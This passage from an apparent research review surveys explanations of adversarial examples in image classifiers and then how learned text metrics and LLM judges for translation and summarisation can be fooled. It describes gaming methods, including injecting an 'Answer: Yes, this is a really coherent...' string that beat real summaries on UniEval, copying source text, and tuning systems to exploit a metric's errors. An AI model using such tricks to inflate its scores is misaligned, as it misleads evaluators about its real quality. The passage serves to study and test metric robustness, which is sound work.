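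The number of dimensions seems to matter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared the same images at different resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold, from 0.000667 to 0.0000432, as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. This fits the linear argument, but the study leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or some property of neural networks.

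### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues start from the fact that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

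E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

Here E means the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a classifier can take a coarse and a fine measurement of each image. The coarse one averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Used alone, the coarse measurement identifies the class 84 per cent of the time and the fine one 98 per cent, so training will favour the fine one. But if an attacker can shift each measurement by 8/255, or about 0.031, accuracy falls to 83 per cent with the coarse measurement and to 13 per cent with the fine one.

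To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, and used projected gradient descent to perturb the image until the classifier gave that answer. For CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, so the picture looked unchanged.
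3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that any person would call a cat might now have the label "ship".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on normal, unperturbed images with correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that mapped each class to the next one on the list. Restricted ImageNet, their other dataset, groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect".

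| Images used to train the new classifier | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the perturbations contained real information about the target classes, which the new classifier learned and then recognised in normal images. The fixed rule is a stricter test than random targets. With random targets, a perturbation might add a faint visible trace of the target class, which could help a little. Under the fixed rule, every visible cat was labelled "deer", so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would call normal cats deer and score close to zero.

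One objection is that the new classifier just copied the old one, as a student network can learn from a teacher's answers even on odd inputs. Ilyas and colleagues reply in the exchange in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot be copying parameters. If it copies useful features, that is what they hypothesized.

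They also tried to remove the fragile features. They adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to the picture as it did to a given training image. They then gave the picture that image's label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with 85.4 per cent accuracy on normal images and 21.85 per cent robust accuracy at the full budget of 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training had given a robust accuracy of zero, and adversarial training 70.90 per cent. Changing only the data therefore made the classifier more robust, though its robust accuracy was less than a third of that from adversarial training.

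### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no useful information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that exploit aberrations of one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, first reproduced the original results on CIFAR-10, with 62.0 per cent accuracy for random targets and 33.4 per cent for the fixed rule. They then repeated both experiments using only perturbations that fooled the attacked network without changing the predictions of separately trained copies. Classifiers trained on those images scored 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the same as guessing.

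These "adversarial bugs" are also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training, about 86 per cent of them were classified correctly again, whereas 95 per cent of examples from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label.

To estimate how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting parameters. For each successful attack, they measured how much the copies' average output changed, relative to the typical difference between normal images of the two classes involved. A value near zero indicates a bug. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6 per cent of successful attacks had a value below 0.1, but only 0.2 per cent did at the usual budget of 8/255. Attackers with a moderate budget therefore rarely need bugs, because they can change the fragile features instead.

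The two weaknesses respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters around which the loss is flat, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent. But the average L2 change needed to manipulate the fragile features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network.

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment of training a classifier on the cleaned-up images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0 per cent, against 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks still used fragile features, so bugs don't explain the low robustness. The new network had learned fragile patterns even from images designed to carry robust ones. The features a classifier learns depend on how it processes images as well as on which images it sees, so the original claim that vulnerability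 is a property of the data needs some qualification.

### The size of a class region

Fragile features explain why slightly altering a real picture can change how a network classifies it, but networks also classify pure noise with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues try to explain both facts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90 per cent. They hypothesize that this set is so large that part of it lies close to almost any image.

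They sampled it with the gradient method that turned noise into a confident "cat", then computed the samples' participation ratio:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

The λⱼ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' components along them are uncorrelated. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 20. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an undefended network on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for natural images of one class. Another estimate, which uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than people would.

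Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to relate dimension to distance. They replace the region with a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D available dimensions and has no thickness in the others. They then choose its centre c and an image x at random, with each number uniform between 0 and 1, and ask how far x is from the ellipsoid.

- Each number in x has a variance of 1/12, and so does each number in c. Their difference has a variance of 1/6.
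- In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, x must move the whole way. This contributes exactly (D − d)/6 to the average squared distance.
- In the other d directions, x starts about √(d/6) from the centre. It needs to move only as far as the ellipsoid's surface.

If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the result is

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

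The last term approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R and assumes that d is large enough for nearly all random points to lie at about the same distance from the centre. In a simulation with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, because a sphere ignores the ellipsoid's short radii, along which x must move further.

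The model explains the trend better than it explains the actual size of adversarial perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, about four times the longest change that the usual L∞ budget allows on CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone does not determine distance. A region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to lie close to everything. If d = 3,072 but R = 1, the formula gives about 467, nearly as large as for a low-dimensional ellipsoid.

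They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70 per cent. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions that were further from random starting points. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, an undefended network's regions had over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions.

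Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images. But in a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, following the gradient from noise produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer instead of more noise.

These results are correlations, and training that makes a network robust might shrink its regions as a side effect. The two measurements are also not independent. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, so a short walk from noise to the region almost guarantees that the samples' ratio will be high. Dimension is also only a rough guide to robustness. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21 per cent still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to that of a network with no robustness.

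### Superposition

The fourth explanation concerns how a network stores features internally. Suppose that a layer represents each feature by a direction vⱼ and that its output is h = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is present. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Superposition is the storage of more features than dimensions in a form from which later layers can still approximately recover them. When a later layer reads feature j, it gets

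vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

with each vector scaled to length one. The sum is interference from the other features. A typical image activates few features, so the interference is small. But suppose that 100 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by just 0.03 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.3 to the "dog" reading, enough to close the gap in the earlier picture of a cat. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, but superposition explains why unrelated features affect the score at all.

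Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more features and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody knows the true features of ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks trained to describe a layer's activity using a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers have less superposition. Perturbing images with projected gradient descent also raised the number of active features in the final stage from about 126 to 351 per image. Gorton and Lewis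 had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the classifier robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the right answer is always known. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. After an attack they could recompute the correct class, which ensured that the network was wrong and the answer had not simply changed. Their network was linear and had to squeeze the classes into fewer dimensions. If W is the matrix that does the squeezing and w_j and w_k are the directions that read out classes j and k, the most efficient perturbation from j to k is

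δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with zero for random directions. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes without overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between classes in the last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7 per cent accurate. With ten dimensions, its accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent and the correlation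 fell to 0.16. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate classifier, although earlier layers may also contain superposition.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to fragile features. In artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made a small network discard exactly the 70 weak ones, so it had fewer features to store. But Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones, so a perturbation could easily overwhelm the weak ones, and examined only a range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently discards more features. The experiment shows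 that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how much the mechanism matters in real classifiers.

### Which causes are sufficient, and which are necessary?

Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. For example, small perturbations almost always fool the linear classifier that separates threes from sevens, even though it has a single output direction and no stored features that could overlap.

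Linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples. One linear network, with as many dimensions as classes, had none. The correct answer in its task also depends linearly on the input, and the network had learned the right rule. Adversarial examples need a mismatch between what the network responds to and what the judge cares about. Linearity in many dimensions lets an attacker exploit a small mismatch with a small change to the input.

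Reliance on fragile features is such a mismatch, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that it is enough to keep classifiers vulnerable unless training discourages it. Classifiers can also be vulnerable without this reliance, because of bugs. Salvatore and colleagues instead claim that full robustness requires a network's regions to be about as low-dimensional as those of human concepts. Results from their 18 networks are consistent with this, but none of the networks comes close enough to the human level to test it.

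### Transfer and the cost in accuracy

An attack built on one network often works on another, and some explanations account for this better than others. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained for the same task learn similar, roughly linear functions. They built adversarial examples against a deep network and tested them on two simpler classifiers. When a linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6 per cent of the time. An RBF network matched the deep network's wrong class in 54.3 per cent of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues add that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

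Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features from similar data. They trained five architectures on the apparently mislabelled images, and those that scored higher on normal images were also more susceptible to attacks built using the original network. Perturbations designed not to transfer also fit this explanation, since a new classifier learned nothing from them.

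Superposition is another reason why networks might arrange the same features in similar ways. In the artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues varied which classes tended to appear together. When the classes were independent, each network arranged them differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data fixed the arrangement, 98 per cent transferred. Region size explains transfer less well, because two networks might both have a large "dog" region near a photograph of a cat, but in different directions.

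Fragile features also most directly explain why robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on normal images. In the example with two measurements, a classifier that ignores the fine one loses its best evidence. This loss is not inevitable, because Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not produce such a classifier. Superposition implies a loss of capacity, because a network that avoids overlap between features can store fewer of them. The linear account predicts difficulty in training more than a loss of accuracy. Region size alone predicts no loss, since a network could in principle reject the noise and still accept every real photograph.

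### What would have to hold for text

None of these explanations is specific to vision, but the experiments all rely on continuous inputs such as pixel values. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1 per cent but cannot make such a small change to a word. Changing a word replaces its embedding with another, often distant, one, and a reader can see the change. A text scorer also outputs a number, so an attacker usually wants to raise the score as far as possible rather than cross a class boundary. Each explanation therefore applies to text scorers only if its premise holds for them.

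| Explanation | Premise for a text scorer |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Many small effects add up in the score, and real sequences of words can produce them together |
| Fragile features | Human ratings correlate with patterns that people do not regard as quality, and the scorer relies on those patterns |
| Region size | Far more texts receive high scores than people would rate highly |
| Superposition | The scorer's layers store overlapping features, and real text can activate them in unusual combinations |

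The design of language models alone makes some of these premises plausible. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an open language model, uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 possible tokens, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. A scorer with one output has no such overlap in its last layer, so any superposition would have to be in earlier layers. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any given word, exponentially many meaningless sequences would lead a language model to confidently predict that word next. They did not measure this, and a scorer trained on human ratings might behave differently.

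## What counts as an adversarial example for a text metric

The image findings apply to text metrics only if four premises hold: the scorer is a deep network, small changes to a text move its score, an attacker can find such changes, and the changes can alter a ranking of systems. BLEURT, COMET, MetricX and LLM judges are deep networks. BLEU is not, since it only counts shared words, and BERTScore applies a fixed formula to a network's embeddings. The other three premises are harder to check, because it isn't obvious what counts as a small change to a text, or why someone competing on a benchmark would make only small changes.

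### Words, sizes and scores

Because words are discrete, following the gradient usually leads to an embedding that belongs to no actual word. Most attacks on text therefore try replacement words and check how the score changes. The number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of words replaced. In a 20-word sentence with 50 plausible substitutes for each word, there are 1,000 ways to change one word and over 142 million ways to change three.

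No simple measure of distance separates harmless edits from harmful ones either. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example *Jane loves Joe*. *Joe loves Jane* uses exactly the same words but means something else, while *It is Joe that Jane adores* looks quite different but means the same. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for automatically rewording text, reports that the amount of editing was almost unrelated to whether a model classified the meaning as unchanged.

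Since a metric outputs a number instead of a class, its mistakes are a matter of degree. Let m(t) be the metric's score for a text t and q(t) the score that a competent human judge would give it on the same scale. If someone edits t into t′, the metric misjudges the edit by

[m(t′) − m(t)] − [q(t′) − q(t)].

A negative result means that the metric scored the edit too low, and a positive result means that it scored the edit too high. A metric can also be wrong about a text that isn't an edited version of another, in which case only m(t) − q(t) matters.

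### What a benchmark entrant may change

Image researchers mostly assume that the attacker is given a picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers are restricted in this way. They use the broad definition of an adversarial example, which sets no limit on the size of a change, and sort attackers by what they may submit. The last column of the table applies their categories to translation.

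| Constraint | Images, video or sound | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given photograph with changes nobody can see | A given translation with changes no reader can see |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed | A given translation, reworded with the same meaning |
| Non-suspicious input | A harmless-sounding advert that triggers a voice assistant | Any text that a reader would take for a real translation |
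| Content-constrained input | Any picture of a cat | Any text that contains certain required information |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Any string of characters |

People who watch the pirated match want the pirate to succeed and don't mind obvious cropping, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. An entrant in a translation benchmark has even more freedom, because they write the whole output from a source sentence and have no existing output to stay close to. If software does all the scoring and nobody reads the results, the entrant can write anything. If the organisers read samples, the output has to pass for a real translation, which is still a much looser limit than a perturbation budget. A metric could therefore withstand every small edit and still give a high score to a text that is nothing like a translation.

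Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. When attackers commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect their inputs and train on them. The owner of a frozen metric moves first and gives up the chance to revise it in response to attacks.

### Three kinds of error

A metric's score may fall even though the meaning has not changed. Leiter and colleagues attacked the translation *This was a huge step for a cool season* by replacing *huge* with *massive*, and all the annotators agreed that the translation was as good as before. The attack still succeeded against SentCHR, a metric that counts shared characters. Success in this experiment meant moving a translation from the top third of scores to the bottom third.

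An adversarial example can also change the meaning of a text while the score stays high. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) changed *Two men are sitting down* to *Two women are standing down*. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a vector so that software can compare meanings, still rated the two sentences similar enough to count as paraphrases.

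Finally, a worthless text may score highly. UniEval, a metric for summaries, asks a language model questions such as "Is this a coherent summary?" and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the summaries with a text that began "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and included a similar claim about relevance. It scored 0.905 on average, while the dataset's own reference summaries scored 0.864. This text is a simple universal output, because it contains nothing about any article and an entrant could submit it for all of them.

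High scores for worthless text are the most useful of these errors to someone gaming a benchmark, because they remove the need to do the task. Missed damage does not raise the score, but it lets a system leave out half of a summary or guess at names without being penalized, so its developers can concentrate on whatever the metric does reward.

When a metric lowers a translation's score for a rewording that keeps the meaning, an entrant can use the same error to raise their score. If *huge* scores higher than *massive*, an entrant who tries both and keeps the higher-scoring one gains points without translating any better.

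GAMBIT+, one of the sets of difficult cases submitted to WMT25, shows how large such differences can be. Its source texts mention people's occupations but not their gender, and each comes with a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical. Lavie and colleagues report that the average normalised gap between the two translations' scores was over 100 per cent for the metric UvA-MT and over 70 per cent for rankedCOMET, but under 4 per cent for variants of Polycand. Most of the metrics favoured masculine translations overall, although the preference often reversed for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. A translation system could therefore raise its score on many of these metrics just by following gender stereotypes.

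### Searching for small edits

Word-substitution attacks such as BERT-Attack and TextFooler work through a sentence in roughly the same way:

1. Estimate how much each word contributes to the score, for example by removing it and scoring the sentence again.
2. Take the most important word and propose replacements. BERT-Attack uses words that BERT predicts for that position, and TextFooler uses words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech.
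3. Discard any replacement that a second model rates as too different in meaning from the original.
4. Stop if one of the remaining replacements moves the score far enough. Otherwise go on to the next most important word. TextFooler first keeps the replacement that came closest.

Character-level attacks do the same with letters, which they swap, delete, insert or replace.

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, ran four searches of this general kind against BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, using only query access. They searched for edits to 19,000 German-to-English translations by systems entered in WMT in 2012, 2017 and 2022. They rescaled each metric to have a standard deviation of 1 on these translations, then looked for edits that lowered the score by more than 1. To keep the sentences fluent, they rejected edits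 that made a sentence too much less predictable to the language model GPT-2. The table gives the share of 2022 translations for which each search found such an edit.

| Search method | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE (replaces, inserts or merges words) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 20.7% |
| Faster Genetic (substitutes words) | 70.8% | 75.1% | 11.8% |
| Input Reduction (deletes words) | 43.8% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
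| DeepWordBug (edits letters) | 9.1% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

So an attacker can easily find small edits that move these scores. Some of those changes in score may have been justified, because the search didn't require edits to preserve meaning. Huang and Baldwin therefore paid people to rate 2,800 of the original translations and 2,800 edited ones. One edit changed the end of *Note: I don't have an oven, just a large pot* to *just a large casserole*. The human rating fell by 0.951 standard deviations and the COMET score by 2.444. By the formula above, COMET's error was −2.444 + 0.951 ≈ −1.49, which means that a lower score was justified but the drop was far too large.

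Three metrics, three years and four search methods gave 36 combinations. In 25 of them, the metric's scores fell by significantly more than the human ratings. Some of this excess comes from the design, because the search kept only edits that lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation. Any imperfect metric will appear to penalize edits too heavily when they are selected for their large score drops.

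Selection does not so easily explain why the effect depended on the year. On the 2022 translations, which were the best, the two word-substituting searches reduced BLEURT's correlation with human ratings by over 0.2 and COMET's by over 0.4. Huang and Baldwin think this is because both metrics had been trained on earlier, weaker translations and could not reliably score good ones that had been slightly altered. If they are right, a frozen metric should become less reliable on such altered translations as translation systems improve.

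The letter-editing search had the least success on average, but heavier noise can remove nearly all of a metric's correlation with human judgements. In *Layer or Representation Space*, Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) replaced letters with similar-looking symbols. When each letter had a 30 per cent chance of replacement, BERTScore's average correlation with human judgements fell from 0.318 to 0.033. BERT splits unfamiliar spellings into fragments, which obscures the original words. A version of BERTScore built on ByT5, a network that processes text character by character, fell only from 0.290 to 0.264. However, Vu and colleagues made these changes in the reference translations, which an entrant does not control.

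### Checking that the meaning survived

For images, a perturbation budget stands in for human judgement, and checking it takes only arithmetic. Attacks on text usually rely on another neural network. If S is a network that rates how similar two texts are, and τ is a threshold, a typical attack on a classifier F counts an edit from x to x′ as a success when

F(x′) ≠ F(x)  and  S(x, x′) ≥ τ.

Morris points out that S may be the network at fault. The sentence about two men came from a test of whether a statement follows from the premise *Two bearded men sit side by side*. When the sentence was edited to *Two women are standing down*, the classifier correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". The encoder rated the two versions as similar, so the usual procedure would count the new answer as an error by the classifier. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples.

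To find out how common these errors are, Morris attacked the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words in each text with antonyms and looking for cases where the similarity stayed above the threshold. He then compared how many of these errors passed each model with how many ordinary adversarial examples passed, over a range of thresholds. The resulting measure is zero for a model that gives no protection against antonyms, and higher is better.

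The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730 on nine combinations of dataset and classifier. BERTScore scored between 0.290 and 0.590 and was worse on all nine, though once by only 0.001. Morris calls BERTScore nearly ineffectual as a check on meaning. That seems too strong given these scores, but this widely used metric did miss reversals of meaning. Ordinary adversarial examples were still more than twice as common as second-order ones, so Morris concludes that most published attacks on classifiers may be genuine.

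Attacks on metrics are much more prone to this problem. A translation metric is itself roughly a model of similarity in meaning, so Huang and Baldwin note that a successful attack may reveal either a faulty metric or a faulty constraint. The experiment by Leiter and colleagues shows how misleading the success rate can be. They took 440 German-to-English translations that every metric placed in its top third, and used BERT-Attack, TextFooler and a stricter version of TextFooler to try to move each one into the bottom third.

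BERT-Attack and TextFooler succeeded most often against supervised metrics, which are trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT. They succeeded less often against metrics that compare embeddings, such as BERTScore, and least often against overlap metrics, such as BLEU. At first glance, this suggests that training on human ratings makes a metric fragile.

Three of the researchers then read 240 of the successful attacks and judged, on average, that only 9 per cent had left the translation as good as before. Typical edits turned *It is simply too early for that* into *It is simply too after for that*, or *several hours a day* into *several calendar a dag*. A good metric should lower its score for such edits, so the high success rate against supervised metrics partly reflects their sensitivity to real damage. BLEU's score was hard to lower, but the edits that did lower it preserved meaning better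 than those that worked against other metrics, which suggests that its drops were more often unwarranted.

Leiter and colleagues sampled from the most and least promising tenths of these attacks, so their figure of 9 per cent is not an estimate for all of them. Their annotators also agreed only moderately about whether an edit had changed the quality (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The stricter version of TextFooler preserved meaning better but seldom succeeded, and its highest success rate was 22 per cent, against the supervised metric TransQuest.

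By contrast, Morris cites human studies in which about 65 per cent of attacks on classifiers preserved the meaning. Leiter and colleagues suggest why valid attacks on metrics are harder to construct. Changing *Bill is rich* to *Tom is rich* does not alter the sentiment, so it is a fair test of a sentiment classifier, but the same change makes a translation of a sentence about Bill wrong. Very few word substitutions leave a translation exactly as good as it was.

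Huang and Baldwin found a way to expose some errors without settling what a text means. They searched for edits that BERTScore rated as close to the original translation but much worse than the original when compared with the reference. For example, adding the word *good* to a sentence about *Latin American ingredients* reduced the similarity to the original by 0.268 and the score against the reference by 0.402. Word-level attacks found such contradictions in 0.2 to 5.8 per cent of 4,000 sentences, depending on the search method and the year, while letter edits produced none.

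Checking whether an edit preserves a text's meaning remains a problem. In 2026, *perturber* still relies on a model to do this. The model classified all formatting changes as preserving the meaning, but only 74 per cent of edits to individual words.

### Damage that metrics miss

Researchers can more easily show that a metric is too lenient, because they can make a text indisputably worse. He et al. introduced one kind of error at a time into human-written texts and checked whether the average score fell. A metric failed a test if the damaged texts did not score lower than the originals, or if adding more damage did not lower the score further.

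Several metrics failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries. BERTScore's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that a summary has three sentences of equal length, whose words match the reference with average similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Its precision is 0.7, and if its recall is also 0.7, then F = 0.7. Deleting the last two sentences raises the precision to 0.9. If recall falls to 0.58,

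F = 2 × 0.9 × 0.58 / (0.9 + 0.58) ≈ 0.71.

The score rose slightly even though two thirds of the summary had been removed. He et al. found the same pattern on news summaries, where precision rose as recall fell. They suggest this happens because different summaries of an article are most alike at the start. Every metric passed the same test on single translated sentences from WMT. The candidates there were human translations almost identical to the references, so the missing words were easy to detect.

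Other metrics score a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it. He et al. tested one based on GPT-2 with random sequences of the ten most common four-token phrases in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Higher scores are better on this metric, and these meaningless sequences scored −4.5, while real paragraphs scored −25.6. Similar sequences did not get misleadingly high scores on the translation and summarisation metrics, probably because they matched neither the source nor the reference.

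BLEU passed every translation test in the study, although it agrees less well with human ratings than the neural metrics that failed some of them. He et al. warn that dishonest entrants could use some of the tests to cheat, including injecting a "Yes" answer and copying the source text instead of translating it. An early reference-free version of COMET was among the metrics that failed the copying test. Comparing scores from several metrics offers some protection. For example, the injected answer beat real summaries on UniEval but scored only 0.126 on ROUGE-L, an overlap metric, compared with 0.286 for the real summaries.

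### Do current metrics still fail?

Newer metrics use larger networks, and some train on artificial bad translations, but tests from 2025 still show that they miss damage and give high scores to nonsense. CoDrift, another set of cases submitted to WMT25, contains 3,326 items based on translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Lavie and colleagues report that popular metrics that work without a reference, including CometKiwi and MetricX, often give these translations high scores. Such texts would not be hard for an entrant to produce, since the set's creators generated them with language models.

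Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, tested the WMT25 metrics on much worse translations than the competition normally includes. They saved copies of a Japanese-to-Chinese system at six stages of its training. The earliest copy produced almost entirely unreadable text, but UvA-MT scored it about as highly as the systems entered in the competition. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 were also unreliable at ranking the worst copies.

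UvA-MT's score is the average probability that a language model assigns to the words of the translation. Text from very early in training tends to be repetitive as well as meaningless, so UvA-MT may have the same weakness that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 three years earlier. The test covers only one language pair. Knowles and colleagues also note an improvement. In earlier years some metrics gave the same score to a great many different texts, but none did in 2025.

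*Remedy-R* (2025) reports that, on the 2024 edition of the same test, COMET-22 and MetricX-24 sometimes gave high scores to nonsense or copies of the source. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing metric, but it agrees with the results of Knowles and colleagues.

There is less evidence that current metrics overreact to harmless edits. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, found that paraphrases and synonyms hardly changed COMET's scores, while changes to structure and meaning exposed its limitations. However, the study used typical paraphrases rather than searching for the worst ones, so, like tests of random noise on images, it does not rule out much larger errors in the worst case.

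### From scores to rankings

To rank higher, an entrant has to raise its average score over the whole test set. To gain 0.017 on COMET-22, the gap at which human raters would probably see a significant difference, it could raise every passage's score by 0.017, or raise the scores of one passage in ten by 0.17 and translate the rest honestly. Spot checks would catch the second strategy less often.

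Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, measured how easily small changes reorder real systems. They kept the outputs of nine translation systems unchanged, introduced errors into the human references, and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems switched order in the ranking. Such errors are realistic, since 19 to 87 per cent of reference passages contained at least one mistake in the nine WMT evaluations where annotators also checked the references.

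Five of the seven kinds of error had little effect, reversing at most two pairs. Replacing names, for example the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, reversed five to eight pairs under BERTScore and the overlap metric chrF. It reversed two or three under xCOMET-XXL, a large relative of COMET, and one to three under MetricX-24. xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 also take the source sentence as input, so they had the information needed to detect the wrong name. When only one name was wrong, xCOMET-XXL still scored the translation higher with the faulty reference than with the correct one in 38 per cent of passages.

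The false names raised chrF scores by 43 points on average, which is a reason for caution because a wrong name in the reference should reduce its overlap with a correct translation. GPT-5.5 made the replacements and may also have changed the surrounding wording. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its edits may have a distinctive style. Their test with references in the wrong language avoids this problem, and it reversed three or four pairs under both xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24, but it replaces the whole reference rather than making a small change.

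These tests scored every system against the same altered references. An entrant can do more to shift the rankings by changing only its own output, and only in ways that raise its score. Rankings can shift in a system's favour even without any deliberate choice of words. He et al. trained three sizes of GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia paragraphs and scored the continuations by their probability under various models. When they scored with the smallest GPT-2, the smallest generator came first, at −21.1 against −24.4 for the other two. The same generator came last when they scored with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from a different family.

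## Systems trained or tuned to score well on a learned metric

A developer can exploit a metric's errors without knowing they exist, because training and tuning keep any change that raises the score, whether it improves the text or takes advantage of a mistake in the metric.

### Minimum risk training

Ordinary training makes a translation system assign a higher probability to each word of a human reference translation. In minimum risk training, the system proposes several translations of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to minimise is the risk

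R(θ) = Σ Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y).

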